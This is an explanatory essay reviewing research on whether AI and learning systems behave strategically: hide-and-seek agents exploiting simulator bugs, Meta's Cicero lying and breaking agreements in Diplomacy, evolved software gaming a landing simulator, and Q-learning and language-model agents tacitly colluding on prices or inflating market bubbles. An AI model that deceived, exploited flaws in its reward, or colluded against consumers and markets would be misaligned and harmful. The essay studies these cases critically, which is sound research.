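Games are an obvious place to look for strategic behaviour. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained simulated players at OpenAI in hide-and-seek. At each step after an opening preparation phase, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Players could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they got no reward for doing so. After the first crude running and chasing, new tactics appeared in this order:

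- After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them in place.
- After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to get over the walls.
- Some 10 million games later, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there.
- After 380 million games in total, seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the shelter.
- Hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

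The researchers had expected locking the ramps to be the last stage. Players could ride a box because the simulator let them push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box they were gripping moved with them.

When one side learned a new tactic, the other side's old behaviour brought less reward, and it adapted to win some back. If training counts as part of the system, this is strategic behaviour that nobody programmed. Adapting didn't always restore the lost reward. Hiders' rewards kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time. The skills also didn't transfer well. Baker and colleagues found that hide-and-seek training gave a slight advantage on only three of five new tasks with the same kinds of object.

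Cicero is a program that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Meta intended it to act strategically, so the dispute is about whether it was deceptive. Meta had emphasised its efforts to make Cicero honest, but *AI Deception* (2023) claims that it planned deceptions in advance, broke agreements and told outright lies, including one that implied it had a girlfriend.

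Cicero's line about a girlfriend is weak evidence of strategy, since a language model could produce it just by imitating how people chat. The broken agreements are more interesting, but they have two possible explanations. Either the attack was already part of the plan when Cicero sent the promise, or a later calculation favoured attacking. Telling these apart would require a record of the moves Cicero was planning when it sent each message. An experiment could also make betrayal less advantageous, for example by having other players punish it for the rest of the game, and check whether Cicero then made fewer false promises.

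*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) tested Cicero in games of Diplomacy against people who marked messages they thought were lies. Cicero won nearly every game, even against top players, but the paper disputes that it has mastered the communication the game requires. If that is right, Cicero may owe its victories more to its moves than to its messages, honest or not.

### How far to trust the anecdotes

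Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. The collection shows that such behaviour is possible in many kinds of system, but we can't use it to estimate how often the behaviour occurs, because nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. Surprises are also underreported, since researchers usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and never publish what happened. Bird and Layzell's paper and the hide-and-seek study are stronger evidence because they report a full set-up and the number of runs.

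Many of the stories also depend on errors in a simulator. In one, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier, and it soon got nearly perfect scores. The software was applying a force so large that the stored number rolled over to zero, which the simulator treated as a gentle landing. The trick wouldn't work on a real carrier, but a real aircraft would still experience the enormous force, so a strategy that fails outside the simulator can still be dangerous there. Optimisers can also find shortcuts in physical equipment, as the radio showed.

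### Stock, rides and cooling

Several companies have used reinforcement learning in logistics and industrial control. The fullest accounts cover Amazon (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022, *Deep Inventory Management*), the ride-hailing company Lyft (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023, *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*), Google (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*), and two sites outside Google (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*).

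| System | Objective | What it controls | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon stock ordering | Sales revenue minus the cost of stock | Units of each product to order | About 12% less stock, no detectable change in revenue |
| Lyft driver matching | Drivers' long-term earnings | Which driver gets which ride, every few seconds | 13% fewer requests without an available driver, over $30 million a year in extra revenue |
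| Google data-centre cooling | Low energy use | Cooling equipment, every five minutes | Savings of about 30% |
| Cooling at a university and a commercial building | Low energy use | Twelve settings and switches, every five minutes | Savings of 9% and 13% |

The Amazon result comes from a 26-week trial that randomly divided 10,000 products between the learner and the company's existing system. The learner had trained on past records, with a weekly reward of

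p × min(D, I) − c × a,

where p is the selling price, D the demand, I the stock on hand, c the purchase cost and a the number of units ordered. Madeka and colleagues assume that nothing the program does affects demand, prices, purchase costs or delivery times.

Lyft's program plans further ahead than its task might suggest. It estimates how much a driver at each place and time can expect to earn over the next few hours, and values a ride at the fare plus the change in that estimate. Suppose a driver's current position is worth $100. A $20 ride to a quiet suburb worth $85 is then valued at $5, while a $12 ride to a busy district worth $98 is valued at $10. Other things being equal, the program chooses the $12 ride.

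The estimates update continually, without engineers retraining anything. When demand rose and drivers became scarce in Miami around New Year's Eve, the estimated value of a driver there rose too, and it later returned to the previous week's pattern. This was an uncontrolled version of the intervention test, and it suggests goal-directed behaviour. The evidence does not extend to strategic behaviour. The estimates depend on things like place, time and vehicle type, so the program cannot represent how drivers or a rival company would react to a particular choice. An early version also had a plain fault. Azagirre and colleagues mention that it recommended poor matches because it ignored some complications of the market.

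The cooling systems found methods that surprised people. One of Google's operators was amazed that the program had learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal. Luo and colleagues describe a system that learned to run the cooling towers harder so that the chillers, which refrigerate the water, could use less power. It also learned to correct for sensors that gave slightly wrong readings. These methods were unplanned, but they served the stated objective and were what the owners wanted.

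The size of the savings is less certain than their existence. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted Google's earlier 40% figure, from 2016, because nobody could reproduce it. It also cites savings of 14% to 21% from reinforcement learning in another working data centre.

### Simulated power markets and supply chains

Unlike cooling systems, electricity generators compete with each other. In *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (2020), learning programs placed bids on behalf of generators in a simulated UK market. Programs that controlled enough generating capacity learned to push up the average price, and a price cap of £150 limited this effect.

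High prices don't establish coordination, however. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, looked for tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices or profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. They simulated four generators on a small grid and proposed three tests, all close relatives of the intervention test:

- They force one generator to bid for short-term profit, and check whether the others cut their bids to punish it and later raise them again.
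- They retrain the programs with little memory and little weight on the future, which should lower prices if the restraint depended on foresight.
- They let the generators take turns making their most profitable short-term bid, and check whether the first to deviate gain at first but end up worse off.

In some cases the programs kept profits high in ways that supported a finding of tacit collusion, though nobody had told them to collude. In others, profits were high without clear signs of collusion. Neither simulation shows bidders learning to withhold supply directly, because the programs chose only their prices. A generator that bids too high to be called on in effect withholds its power, but the 2020 paper left direct withholding to future work.

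Recent supply-chain experiments mostly give a narrow job to large language models, which are general-purpose. In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), four of them ran a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier. Small changes in customer demand grew as orders passed up the chain, which economists call the bullwhip effect. The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and the variance of the supplier's orders was 13 to 179 times that of customer demand.

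This amplification need not indicate hoarding, because a fixed textbook rule also produced it, by about 6 times at the retailer and 41 times at the supplier in games without a disruption. The models' orders swung largely because they ordered nothing for a while and then ordered in bulk. A keyword search found no offers of secret payments. It flagged five messages for possible hoarding, but all five turned out to be innocent when read. The search could have missed some cases, and the models had been told that the game recorded violations of its rules.

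The results were also unstable. When Amar reran games with the same settings and customer demand, one measure of amplification changed 17-fold. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) also finds that models' orders can vary between runs even when demand and stock stay the same. Part of the explanation may be an error that human players also make. According to *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026), models don't fully count goods they have ordered but not yet received, so they order again. The paper also describes earlier work that used budget caps to prevent panic buying.

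All of this points to a feedback loop made worse by poor accounting, rather than to strategic hoarding. Buyers have a reason to hoard strategically when a supplier shares out scarce goods in proportion to orders, because a buyer then gains by ordering more than it needs. An experimenter could test for this by announcing that the supplier will go by past sales instead, and seeing whether the inflated orders stop.

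### Why the deployed systems have stayed tame

Nobody has yet shown a deployed logistics system acting strategically. Several features of these tasks probably help to explain this.

Most importantly, little in the training reacts to the program. Water and air don't adapt to counter a cooling system. Amazon's suppliers and rivals could react in reality, but in the replayed records they do the same thing whatever the program orders. The program could never learn from those records to buy up stock to keep it from a competitor, because doing so would never have brought a reward.

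Engineers also limit what the programs can do and how far ahead they look. The learner in the two commercial cooling trials had 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on sensor readings, and it looked only 15 minutes ahead. Deciding how many chillers to run required looking two hours ahead, so the engineers used hand-written rules for that decision. Google kept its program within a narrow operating range, checked each action twice and let operators take over at any time.

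Some companies build the form of a sensible answer into the program. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a full-scale system on Alibaba's shopping platform Tmall that learns a target stock level. The system orders the difference between that target and the stock already in the pipeline, or nothing if the pipeline stock exceeds the target. This rules out the double ordering seen in the supply-chain games. In later work, Amazon researchers also built known features of good ordering policies into their network (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, 2025).

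Experience is scarce too. A cooling system that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. At that rate, it would need more than 800,000 years to match the number of steps the hide-and-seek games had run when box riding appeared. Programs that train in simulators avoid this limit, but they can learn only from reactions the simulator includes.

A less reassuring possibility is that nobody has looked. The company studies measured stock, waiting times and energy, and none reports a test like those for the simulated power market. Lyft's program would be the most interesting to test, because it keeps learning from people who can change their behaviour in response. A shop's pricing program has even more scope for strategy, because the shop's profit depends directly on what rival shops charge next.

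## Do pricing algorithms learn to collude without being told to?

Suppose two shops sell the same product and set their prices once a week. While both charge a high price, each makes $150 a week. If one undercuts the other, it makes $220 that week because it takes many of its rival's customers. The rival then cuts its own price, and each shop makes $100 a week in the price war that follows.

Undercutting gains $70 once and costs $50 in every later week, so whether it pays depends on how much the future counts. With a discount factor of γ, keeping the price high is worth

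150 + 150γ + 150γ² + … = 150 / (1 − γ),

and undercutting is worth

220 + 100γ + 100γ² + … = 220 + 100γ / (1 − γ).

Multiplying both by 1 − γ shows that the high price is at least as good when 150 ≥ 220 − 120γ, that is, when γ is at least 70/120, or about 0.583. This assumes that the price war never ends. If it ended after two weeks, γ would have to be at least 0.785. If it ended after one week, no discount factor would be high enough, because the undercutter would gain $70 and then lose at most $50.

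Keeping prices high in this way is tacit collusion, which mostly escapes competition law because the law targets explicit agreements. Many economists use the word "collusion" only when the threat of retaliation keeps prices high. If prices stay high only because neither shop has noticed that undercutting would be profitable, a cleverer shop could bring them down at any time.

### Learning prices by trial and error

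Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would find such an arrangement by themselves. They used Q-learning, whose running estimates fill a table with a row for each situation s and a column for each price a. The cell Q(s, a) covers the profit from charging a in situation s and the best-looking prices after that. After each period the program updates the cell it has just used:

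new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + γ × max Q(s′, a′)].

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over all prices a′ in that situation. The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets.

The example of the two shops shows how a program can learn from this not to undercut. With γ at 0.95, permanently high prices are worth $3,000 and a permanent price war is worth $2,000. Suppose the program's table lists the value of undercutting as $3,100. The program undercuts, earns $220 and ends up in a price war. With α at 0.15, the new estimate is 0.85 × 3,100 + 0.15 × (220 + 0.95 × 2,000), or $2,953, which is now below the $3,000 value of keeping the price high.

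In the simulated market of Calvano and colleagues, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. Firm 1's sales at prices p₁ and p₂ are

q₁ = e^(8 − 4p₁) / (e^(8 − 4p₁) + e^(8 − 4p₂) + 1),

so the cheaper firm sells more but doesn't take the whole market. The competitive price, at which neither firm could gain in a single period by changing its own price, is about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93. Each program chose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97 and remembered only the two prices of the previous period. That makes 225 situations and 3,375 cells.

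The programs set random prices at first and experimented less over time. In the main experiment, about half of their prices were still random after 173,000 periods. Calvano and colleagues treated learning as complete when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. This took from about 400,000 periods to several million, depending on how much the programs experimented.

They measured the result by the profit gain

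Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π̄ is the average profit per firm after learning, πᴺ the competitive profit and πᴹ the monopoly profit. It is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, it ranged from 70% to 90%. In the main experiment it was 85%, which means that each firm earned about 44% more than the competitive profit.

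| Version of the market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two firms (main experiment) | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | Under 60% |
| Two firms that count the future much less (γ = 0.35) | 16% |
| Two firms with no memory of past prices | Only slightly above what the price list explains |

The price list doesn't contain the exact competitive price, so rounding up to the next listed price would already produce a gain of about 12%.

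### The forced price cut

High prices alone could result from a failure to learn, so Calvano and colleagues also tested whether the programs retaliated against price cuts. After two programs had settled on their prices, the researchers forced one to undercut the other for a single period, charging the price that would earn it the most in that period if the other's price didn't change. The other program followed its learned strategy throughout, and the undercutter returned to its own in the next period.

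The other program responded by cutting its price sharply. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, it cut to about 1.54 on average, a fall of 13%. The undercutter, now setting its own price again, also priced low. Both programs then gradually raised their prices, and in most cases they had returned to their original prices after five to seven periods. When the starting price was 1.78, undercutting reduced the undercutter's discounted profit by 3% to 4%. Across all sessions, the price cut failed to raise the undercutter's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases.

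When one program was forced to cut its price slightly, both programs then charged even less than that price. Calvano and colleagues argue that this overshooting makes sense as punishment but would be hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to a resting point.

The best evidence of strategy is this experiment together with the last two rows of the table. A program without memory can't retaliate, and a program that gives future profits little weight isn't deterred by retaliation. When Calvano and colleagues trained programs under either condition, prices were close to competitive levels. The high prices therefore depend on how a rival can respond, which is characteristic of strategic behaviour.

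### Retaliation or reflex

The price pattern after a forced cut is weaker evidence of collusion than it looks. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives a counterexample with only a high and a low price. Two programs, A and B, charge the high price unless A undercut B in the previous period, in which case both charge the low one. If someone forces A to undercut B once, both charge the low price for one period and then return to the high one, which looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. But if B undercut A in every period, A would keep charging the high price, so no threat of punishment deters B from undercutting.

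When den Boer and colleagues trained Q-learning programs on this two-price market, the programs ended up charging the high price about 75% of the time. But only about 43% of the 1,000 runs ended with both programs using a punishing strategy that was the best reply to the other's.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, went further with the full list of 15 prices. They trained 1,024 pairs, froze them and repeated the forced cut. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and both prices later returned in 98% of them. In these respects the original experiment holds up, but other tests gave a different picture:

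- Forcing one program to raise its price to the monopoly level also made the other cut its price, in 960 pairs.
- In 914 pairs, the two programs would end up at the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from any of the 225 possible situations. The return after a price cut therefore had nothing to do with the cut.
- Against an opponent that charged a high price until undercut and a low one for ever after, 77% of the programs undercut within four periods and never got out of the price war.
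- A single-period undercut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best possible plan against the frozen rival would have raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average.

The training schedule partly explains the last result. In five pairs trained by the original stopping rule, the best plan gained 10.4%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also acknowledge that a real cartel could punish any departure from its agreed price, even an increase. The overshooting doesn't resolve the dispute either, because a lookup table doesn't have to move smoothly towards the point where it settles.

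In their most telling test, they froze the programs so they could no longer learn, then matched programs from different pairs. On a scale from 0 (competitive prices) to 1 (monopoly prices), the original pairs scored 0.67 and the new pairs only 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had made a similar swap but let the programs keep learning. The programs' profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% and then rose quite rapidly, and learning finished in less than a tenth of the original time.

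So the program mostly fails the intervention test once its learning is frozen, but does much better while it is still learning. The frozen program seems to have a habit that fits one particular rival. This habit makes a clumsy price cut unprofitable, but it would not stop a competitor that could work out the best plan. If the program keeps learning, it can form a new habit with a new rival, and it does so because that is profitable.

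### Too slow for any real firm?

Den Boer and colleagues also object that collusive profits arrive too late to matter. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.95, a program's profits after period 165 make up less than 0.1% of its total discounted profit, but the programs take at least 400,000 periods to settle. For the first 165 periods, they set prices almost entirely at random, so any early gains arise because most of the prices available to them are above the competitive price.

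A discount factor (γ) of 0.95 is probably too low for a firm that changes prices every hour, because it makes next week's profit almost worthless today. When den Boer and colleagues tried values of γ closer to 1 in their two-price market, the share of runs that reached collusive strategies fell towards zero. Learning would take too long in any case, since 400,000 periods at one price an hour is about 46 years.

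Den Boer and colleagues also object that the two firms' algorithms have to be closely matched. Both firms use the same algorithm, settings and price list and start at the same moment, and the starting values in their tables require profit figures that neither firm would know. A firm could also earn more by choosing a different algorithm. Den Boer and colleagues tried Exp3, a standard method that ignores rivals' past prices and favours whichever prices have earned most. On a scale where 0 is competitive profit and 1 is monopoly profit, with γ at 0.9999, a firm facing a Q-learning rival could raise its score from 0.49 to 0.62 by switching from Q-learning to Exp3, while the rival's score would fall to 0.26. The version of *Artificial Collusion* published in *Management Science* concludes that so much synchronisation suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement.

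Programs that learn faster partly resolve this. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) replaced the table with neural networks, so that each observation also updates the estimates for nearby prices. The programs maximised average profit without discounting, which removes the 165-period horizon. Some pairs reached collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly pricing. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 36% of the tests and typically gained only hundredths of a percent in the rest. This is a big improvement, but few managers would wait six years for collusive prices, and the simulated market stayed the same throughout.

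Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, confirm that it is hard for every firm to make extra profit when the programs have different settings. When they gave a program a second objective, modelling its opponents' behaviour, the high profits returned. However, *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that random differences in when programs update their prices can reduce collusion, and suggests that the concern may be exaggerated where programs can't easily see a competitor's price.

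Firms could avoid the long wait by training programs in a simulator first. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) considers real-time Q-learning impractical in markets and treats training in advance as closer to practice. However, two firms that each train a program separately and then freeze it are like the swapped partners, whose prices were close to competitive. Collusion would be more likely if the programs kept learning after release, or if both firms bought copies that a single supplier had trained together. Even without advance training, the wait could be short in financial markets, where Calvano and colleagues point out that millions of periods can pass within days.

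### High prices without any threat

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can stay high even when neither program retaliates and both do well for their owners. One seller, the learner, uses a "no-regret" algorithm, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single price would have earned. A second seller then looks for a profitable way to price against the learner. It can even ignore the learner's prices and draw its own at random from a fixed list.

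An invented example shows how this works. Two sellers, one of them a learning algorithm, offer a product that costs nothing to make. The customer will pay up to $10 and buys from the cheaper seller. The algorithm's competitor charges $10 on 60% of days and $5 on the rest, whatever the algorithm does. If the algorithm charges $4.99, it always makes the sale and earns $4.99 a day. If it charges $9.99, it sells on 60% of days and averages about $6 a day, so it learns to charge $9.99. The competitor makes its sales on the $5 days and averages $2 a day. Customers pay about $8 on average, although ordinary competition would have pushed the price close to zero.

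The second seller leaves the learner enough business at high prices to make undercutting unattractive. The learner does what is most profitable, and neither seller punishes the other. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that such a pair of algorithms can be an equilibrium in which neither seller would gain by switching. They also show that prices become competitive in this kind of market if both sellers use one common type of no-regret algorithm. The high-price result also requires the learner to keep its algorithm while the second seller adapts to it, and to see its rival's prices.

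Looking for retaliation will therefore miss some ways of keeping prices high. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) proposes auditing each seller for missed opportunities instead. In the example, the second seller never sells anything at $10. Given the learner's prices, it would have earned far more by charging $9.98 on those days, so it was not maximising its daily profit. The paper argues that if prices stay high, at least one of the two sellers would fail this kind of audit.

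In this example, any strategic behaviour comes from the second seller, whose fixed list is profitable only because of how the learner will respond to it. Whoever or whatever chose the list took that response into account, though the finished program does not react to anything.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu had no record of which stations used pricing software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how stations set prices, then compared profit margins before and after. As Frick summarises the results, mean margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors also adopted the software, but did not change significantly at stations that adopted it alone. The rise happened gradually over about two years.

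If the software's only advantage had been better demand prediction, a station that adopted it alone should also have gained. The software therefore probably did affect competition, and laboratory results are consistent with this. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, had people and trained Q-learning programs set prices in the same simple market. With two sellers, prices were highest when both were programs, and prices with one program and one person were similar to those with two people. With three sellers, a market with one program and two people was more competitive than a market with three people.

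But the petrol study can't show that the software learned to collude. Werner notes that the programs are usually proprietary, so researchers cannot observe them. Some known petrol-pricing programs learn from a fixed set of past data rather than by interacting with rivals. Grondin and colleagues add that firms may have introduced better pricing models at the same time as learning programs. Simple rules can also raise prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites earlier research which found that prices rise for all sellers when some adopt faster pricing technology than others.

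The timing is also hard to explain. Two years of hourly price changes is about 17,500 periods, roughly a third of what Frick's programs needed. Either the software at the petrol stations learned faster than anything in these simulations, or it had learned something useful beforehand, or margins rose for another reason. To find out, an investigator would need copies of the stations' programs, to make one undercut the others and see how they responded.

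Self-learning pricing software is on the market. Werner cites a survey in which 27% of companies that sell pricing tools to online merchants said their algorithms were self-learning. Werner also cites reports that Alibaba and a large Chinese budget hotel group use reinforcement learning. These claims about how the software learns don't show whether it colludes.

### Language models as price setters

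Language models avoid the long training period because they have already gained broad knowledge from text. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put them in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Each model saw every firm's past prices and its own sales, and was told to maximise long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention collusion, retaliation or price wars, or that the competitor was also a computer. Pairs of models quickly reached prices well above the competitive level.

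Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices and profits. When the instructions repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, profits came close to the monopoly level. When they mentioned that a lower price could bring more sales, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. In an August 2026 update, Fish and colleagues report that the main findings also hold for GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model.

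The models write out their reasoning before they choose a price, so Fish and colleagues could test whether that reasoning affects the price. They reset a session to an earlier point and replaced a model's reasoning with a passage from another session that advised avoiding a price war. The model then charged substantially more, which indicates that concern about price wars helps cause the high prices. The models' prices also followed a pattern of reward and punishment, in which a model responded to a rival's low prices with several periods of low prices. A useful further experiment would pair a model with a rival that never retaliates, to see whether the model starts to undercut it.

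*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that differences between the models' settings weaken tacit collusion. A difference in size can strengthen it, because the larger model sets a high price and the smaller one follows. The paper also reports that a plain instruction to avoid collusion affects GPT-5-mini's pricing. Such an instruction couldn't work on a Q-learning program, which doesn't process language. But because wording affects a language model's pricing, a manager who adds a sentence about long-term profit could raise prices without realising it.

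## Could a trading algorithm learn to manipulate a market?

A shop can look up its rival's price, but traders on an exchange usually can't tell who placed which order. They mainly see the price that everyone's orders produce together, which makes it harder for them to police one another. The shared price also gives them something to manipulate, because other people treat it as information about what an asset is worth.

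### How private information makes money

Suppose most investors think a contract is worth $100, while two speculators, A and B, know it will pay $112. They can profit by buying it for less than $112, but each contract they buy raises the price by 1 cent. This is partly because the market maker, a firm that quotes prices and takes the other side of trades, can't distinguish their orders from those of noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to value, such as a need for cash. It therefore treats heavy buying as a sign that some buyers know the contract is worth more, and raises the price. If A and B bought 1,200 contracts between them, the price would reach $112 and they would earn nothing.

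If all the contracts trade at the final price, the speculators' choices look like this:

| | A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each does the best it can alone | 400 | 400 | $108.00 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| They act as a cartel | 300 | 300 | $106.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| A buys more while B holds back | 450 | 300 | $107.50 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

Each earns 12.5% more when both hold back, but either can do even better by buying more while the other holds back. The two shops faced the same temptation. Holding back also leaves the price further from the true value, so everyone else gets worse information.

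### Two programs in a simulated market

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether Q-learning programs would learn to hold back. Each period of their simulation has a new short-lived asset to trade, comparable to an option about to expire. Its value v varies randomly around an average of 1. Two programs receive v as an input and choose how much to buy or sell. A noise trader adds a random order with a typical size (standard deviation) of σ.

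There are also investors who ignore news about the asset, such as pension funds hedging a risk or people who trade on price charts. At a price p, their total demand is

z = −ξ(p − 1),

so they buy when the asset looks cheap against its long-run average and sell when it looks expensive. A larger ξ means that they matter more. The market maker sees y, the combined orders of the programs and the noise trader, and sets the price that it expects to minimise

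(y + z)² + 0.1 × (p − v)².

A program that trades a quantity x earns (v − p)x, where v is the asset's value and p is its price. The market maker sets the price to minimise two penalties, one for ending up with a large holding of its own and one for mispricing the asset. It keeps re-estimating how to do this from the last 10,000 periods.

Each program receives the current value, the previous value and the previous price, but not the other program's orders. With 10 possible values, 31 prices and 15 order sizes, its table has 46,500 cells. The discount factor is 0.95. Dou and colleagues ran each version of the market 1,000 times, ending each run once neither program's strategy had changed for a million periods. They measured profit on the scale that Calvano and colleagues used for pricing programs, on which 0 is competition and 1 is a perfect cartel.

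With ξ at 500 and very little noise (σ = 0.1), the programs averaged about 0.75 on this scale, earning about 10% more than they would have under competition. Each made about 54 per period, at the expense of the investors who ignored news. As noise increased, profits on the scale fell and then rose again. At σ = 100, each program still made about 54, but 20 of the combined total came from the noise trader.

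### Threats in quiet markets, caution in noisy ones

The two ends of that curve have different explanations. In a quiet market, the previous price reflects fairly accurately how aggressively both programs traded. Early in training, when both trade at random, large orders look most profitable. Both programs then compete by placing large orders, and their profit estimates for those orders fall. Eventually each learns that small orders earn more whenever the last price moved only moderately, and small orders keep the next price move moderate too. After a strong price move, large orders still look best, so both programs place them for a while. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, because a price beyond some threshold triggers a punishment, in this case the period of large orders.

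In a noisy market, the programs trade cautiously because unlucky losses lead them to undervalue bold orders. Suppose a cautious order always earns $8, while a bold one either earns $110 or loses $90 with equal probability, for an average of $10. The program's estimate for the bold order starts at the correct $10, and each new result gets a weight of 0.1. A single loss cuts the estimate to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90, or $0. The program now chooses the cautious order, and it can correct the estimate only if it tries the bold one again at random. A single gain raises the estimate to $20, but the program then keeps choosing the bold order, so later results correct the error. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates. Both programs become too cautious, and each one's caution leaves the other a better price.

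Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Their experiments included several forms of the intervention test, and the results differ sharply:

| Change | Quiet market | Noisy market |
|---|---|---|
| Move the price with an unexpected noise order | Both programs trade harder in the next period, if the order is large enough | No response |
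| Force one program to trade harder for one period | It gains at once, then both trade harder and lose money | It gains, and the other does not react |
| Retrain with less weight on future profit | Extra profit falls | Little effect |
| Retrain with more noise | Extra profit falls | Extra profit rises |

When Dou and colleagues removed the previous price from the programs' inputs in the quiet market, the programs could not learn the punishment and their extra profit dropped to zero. Their restraint was therefore strategic, because it depended on how a rival would respond. In the noise-order experiment, an order equal to 0.25% of a program's average trade provoked no reaction. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all provoked roughly the same reaction, although neither program had abandoned its restraint. The programs were responding to a price pattern without identifying who had caused it.

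The noisy-market programs are not very good at maximizing their own profit. Each could earn more by trading more aggressively, and its rival wouldn't respond.

Strategic restraint seems to need a market with extremely little noise. In this simulation, a program's own orders average roughly a hundred units, and the price-trigger mechanism dominates only while the noise level, σ, is below about 3. At a σ of about 20, shared caution dominates instead. Price triggers also disappear, even with little noise, if investors who ignore news are scarce, because the market maker then concentrates on working out the true value and the programs must trade more carefully to hide it.

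Shared caution arises over a much wider range of conditions, but it looks vulnerable to competition, because trading firms employ people to find profitable orders that their software is missing. Dou and colleagues argued in an earlier version of their paper that no speculator would want to adopt a better algorithm, since rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. That argument also gives A and B a reason never to break ranks, and it fails here for the same reason it fails there, unless something deters firms from upgrading first.

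### Whether to call it collusion

Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". The word means a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing, yet Dou and colleagues say that their programs had no agreement, communication or intent.

Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour. Traders collude if they earn more than competitive profits and each could gain in the short term by deviating, at a cost to the others. This definition covers both mechanisms. It would also cover two human traders who were independently too nervous to place large orders, though few people would say they had conspired. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the over-cautious programs might not count as colluding in the terminology of Calvano and colleagues.

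Brown's objection is therefore strong against the noisy-market result but weaker against the quiet-market one, where the programs hold back because trading more aggressively triggers a costly reaction. "Tacit collusion" is an established name for that behavior, although it can be confused with the crime. The damage is the same whatever the behavior is called. Under both mechanisms, higher profits for the programs came with less informative prices and a market in which orders moved the price more.

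### Programs that plan ahead

Holding back does not mislead anyone into trading, but the team's newer work concerns something much closer to ordinary market manipulation. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reported on this work in October. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a simulated market with a few informed speculators, investors who buy because the price has been rising, and arbitrageurs with limited means to trade against mispricing. The speculators can make money by pushing the price too high and then selling to the investors who bought as it rose.

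Suppose good news raises an asset's true value from $100 to $104. Two speculators buy at an average of $103 and drive the price to $106. Other investors see the price rising and buy too, which pushes it to $110. The speculators then sell at an average of $107 as the price falls back to $104, making $4 per unit.

This is harder to coordinate than holding back. Once the price reaches $110, each speculator wants to sell before the other, so a plan that suited both at the start no longer does. And if one speculator spoils the plan early and no bubble forms, the other has little means of punishing it.

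In the experiments, programs trained by reinforcement learning nevertheless learned to create bubbles together and then unwind their positions, without communicating. They did so when trend-following was strong, using more elaborate versions of the price triggers in the earlier study. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, says that their trading amplified a real rise in the asset's value before the price returned to its proper level. In slides for the same talk, Goldstein calls the fall a "crash-like reversal". The programs could also do the reverse, pushing a price too low and profiting from the recovery.

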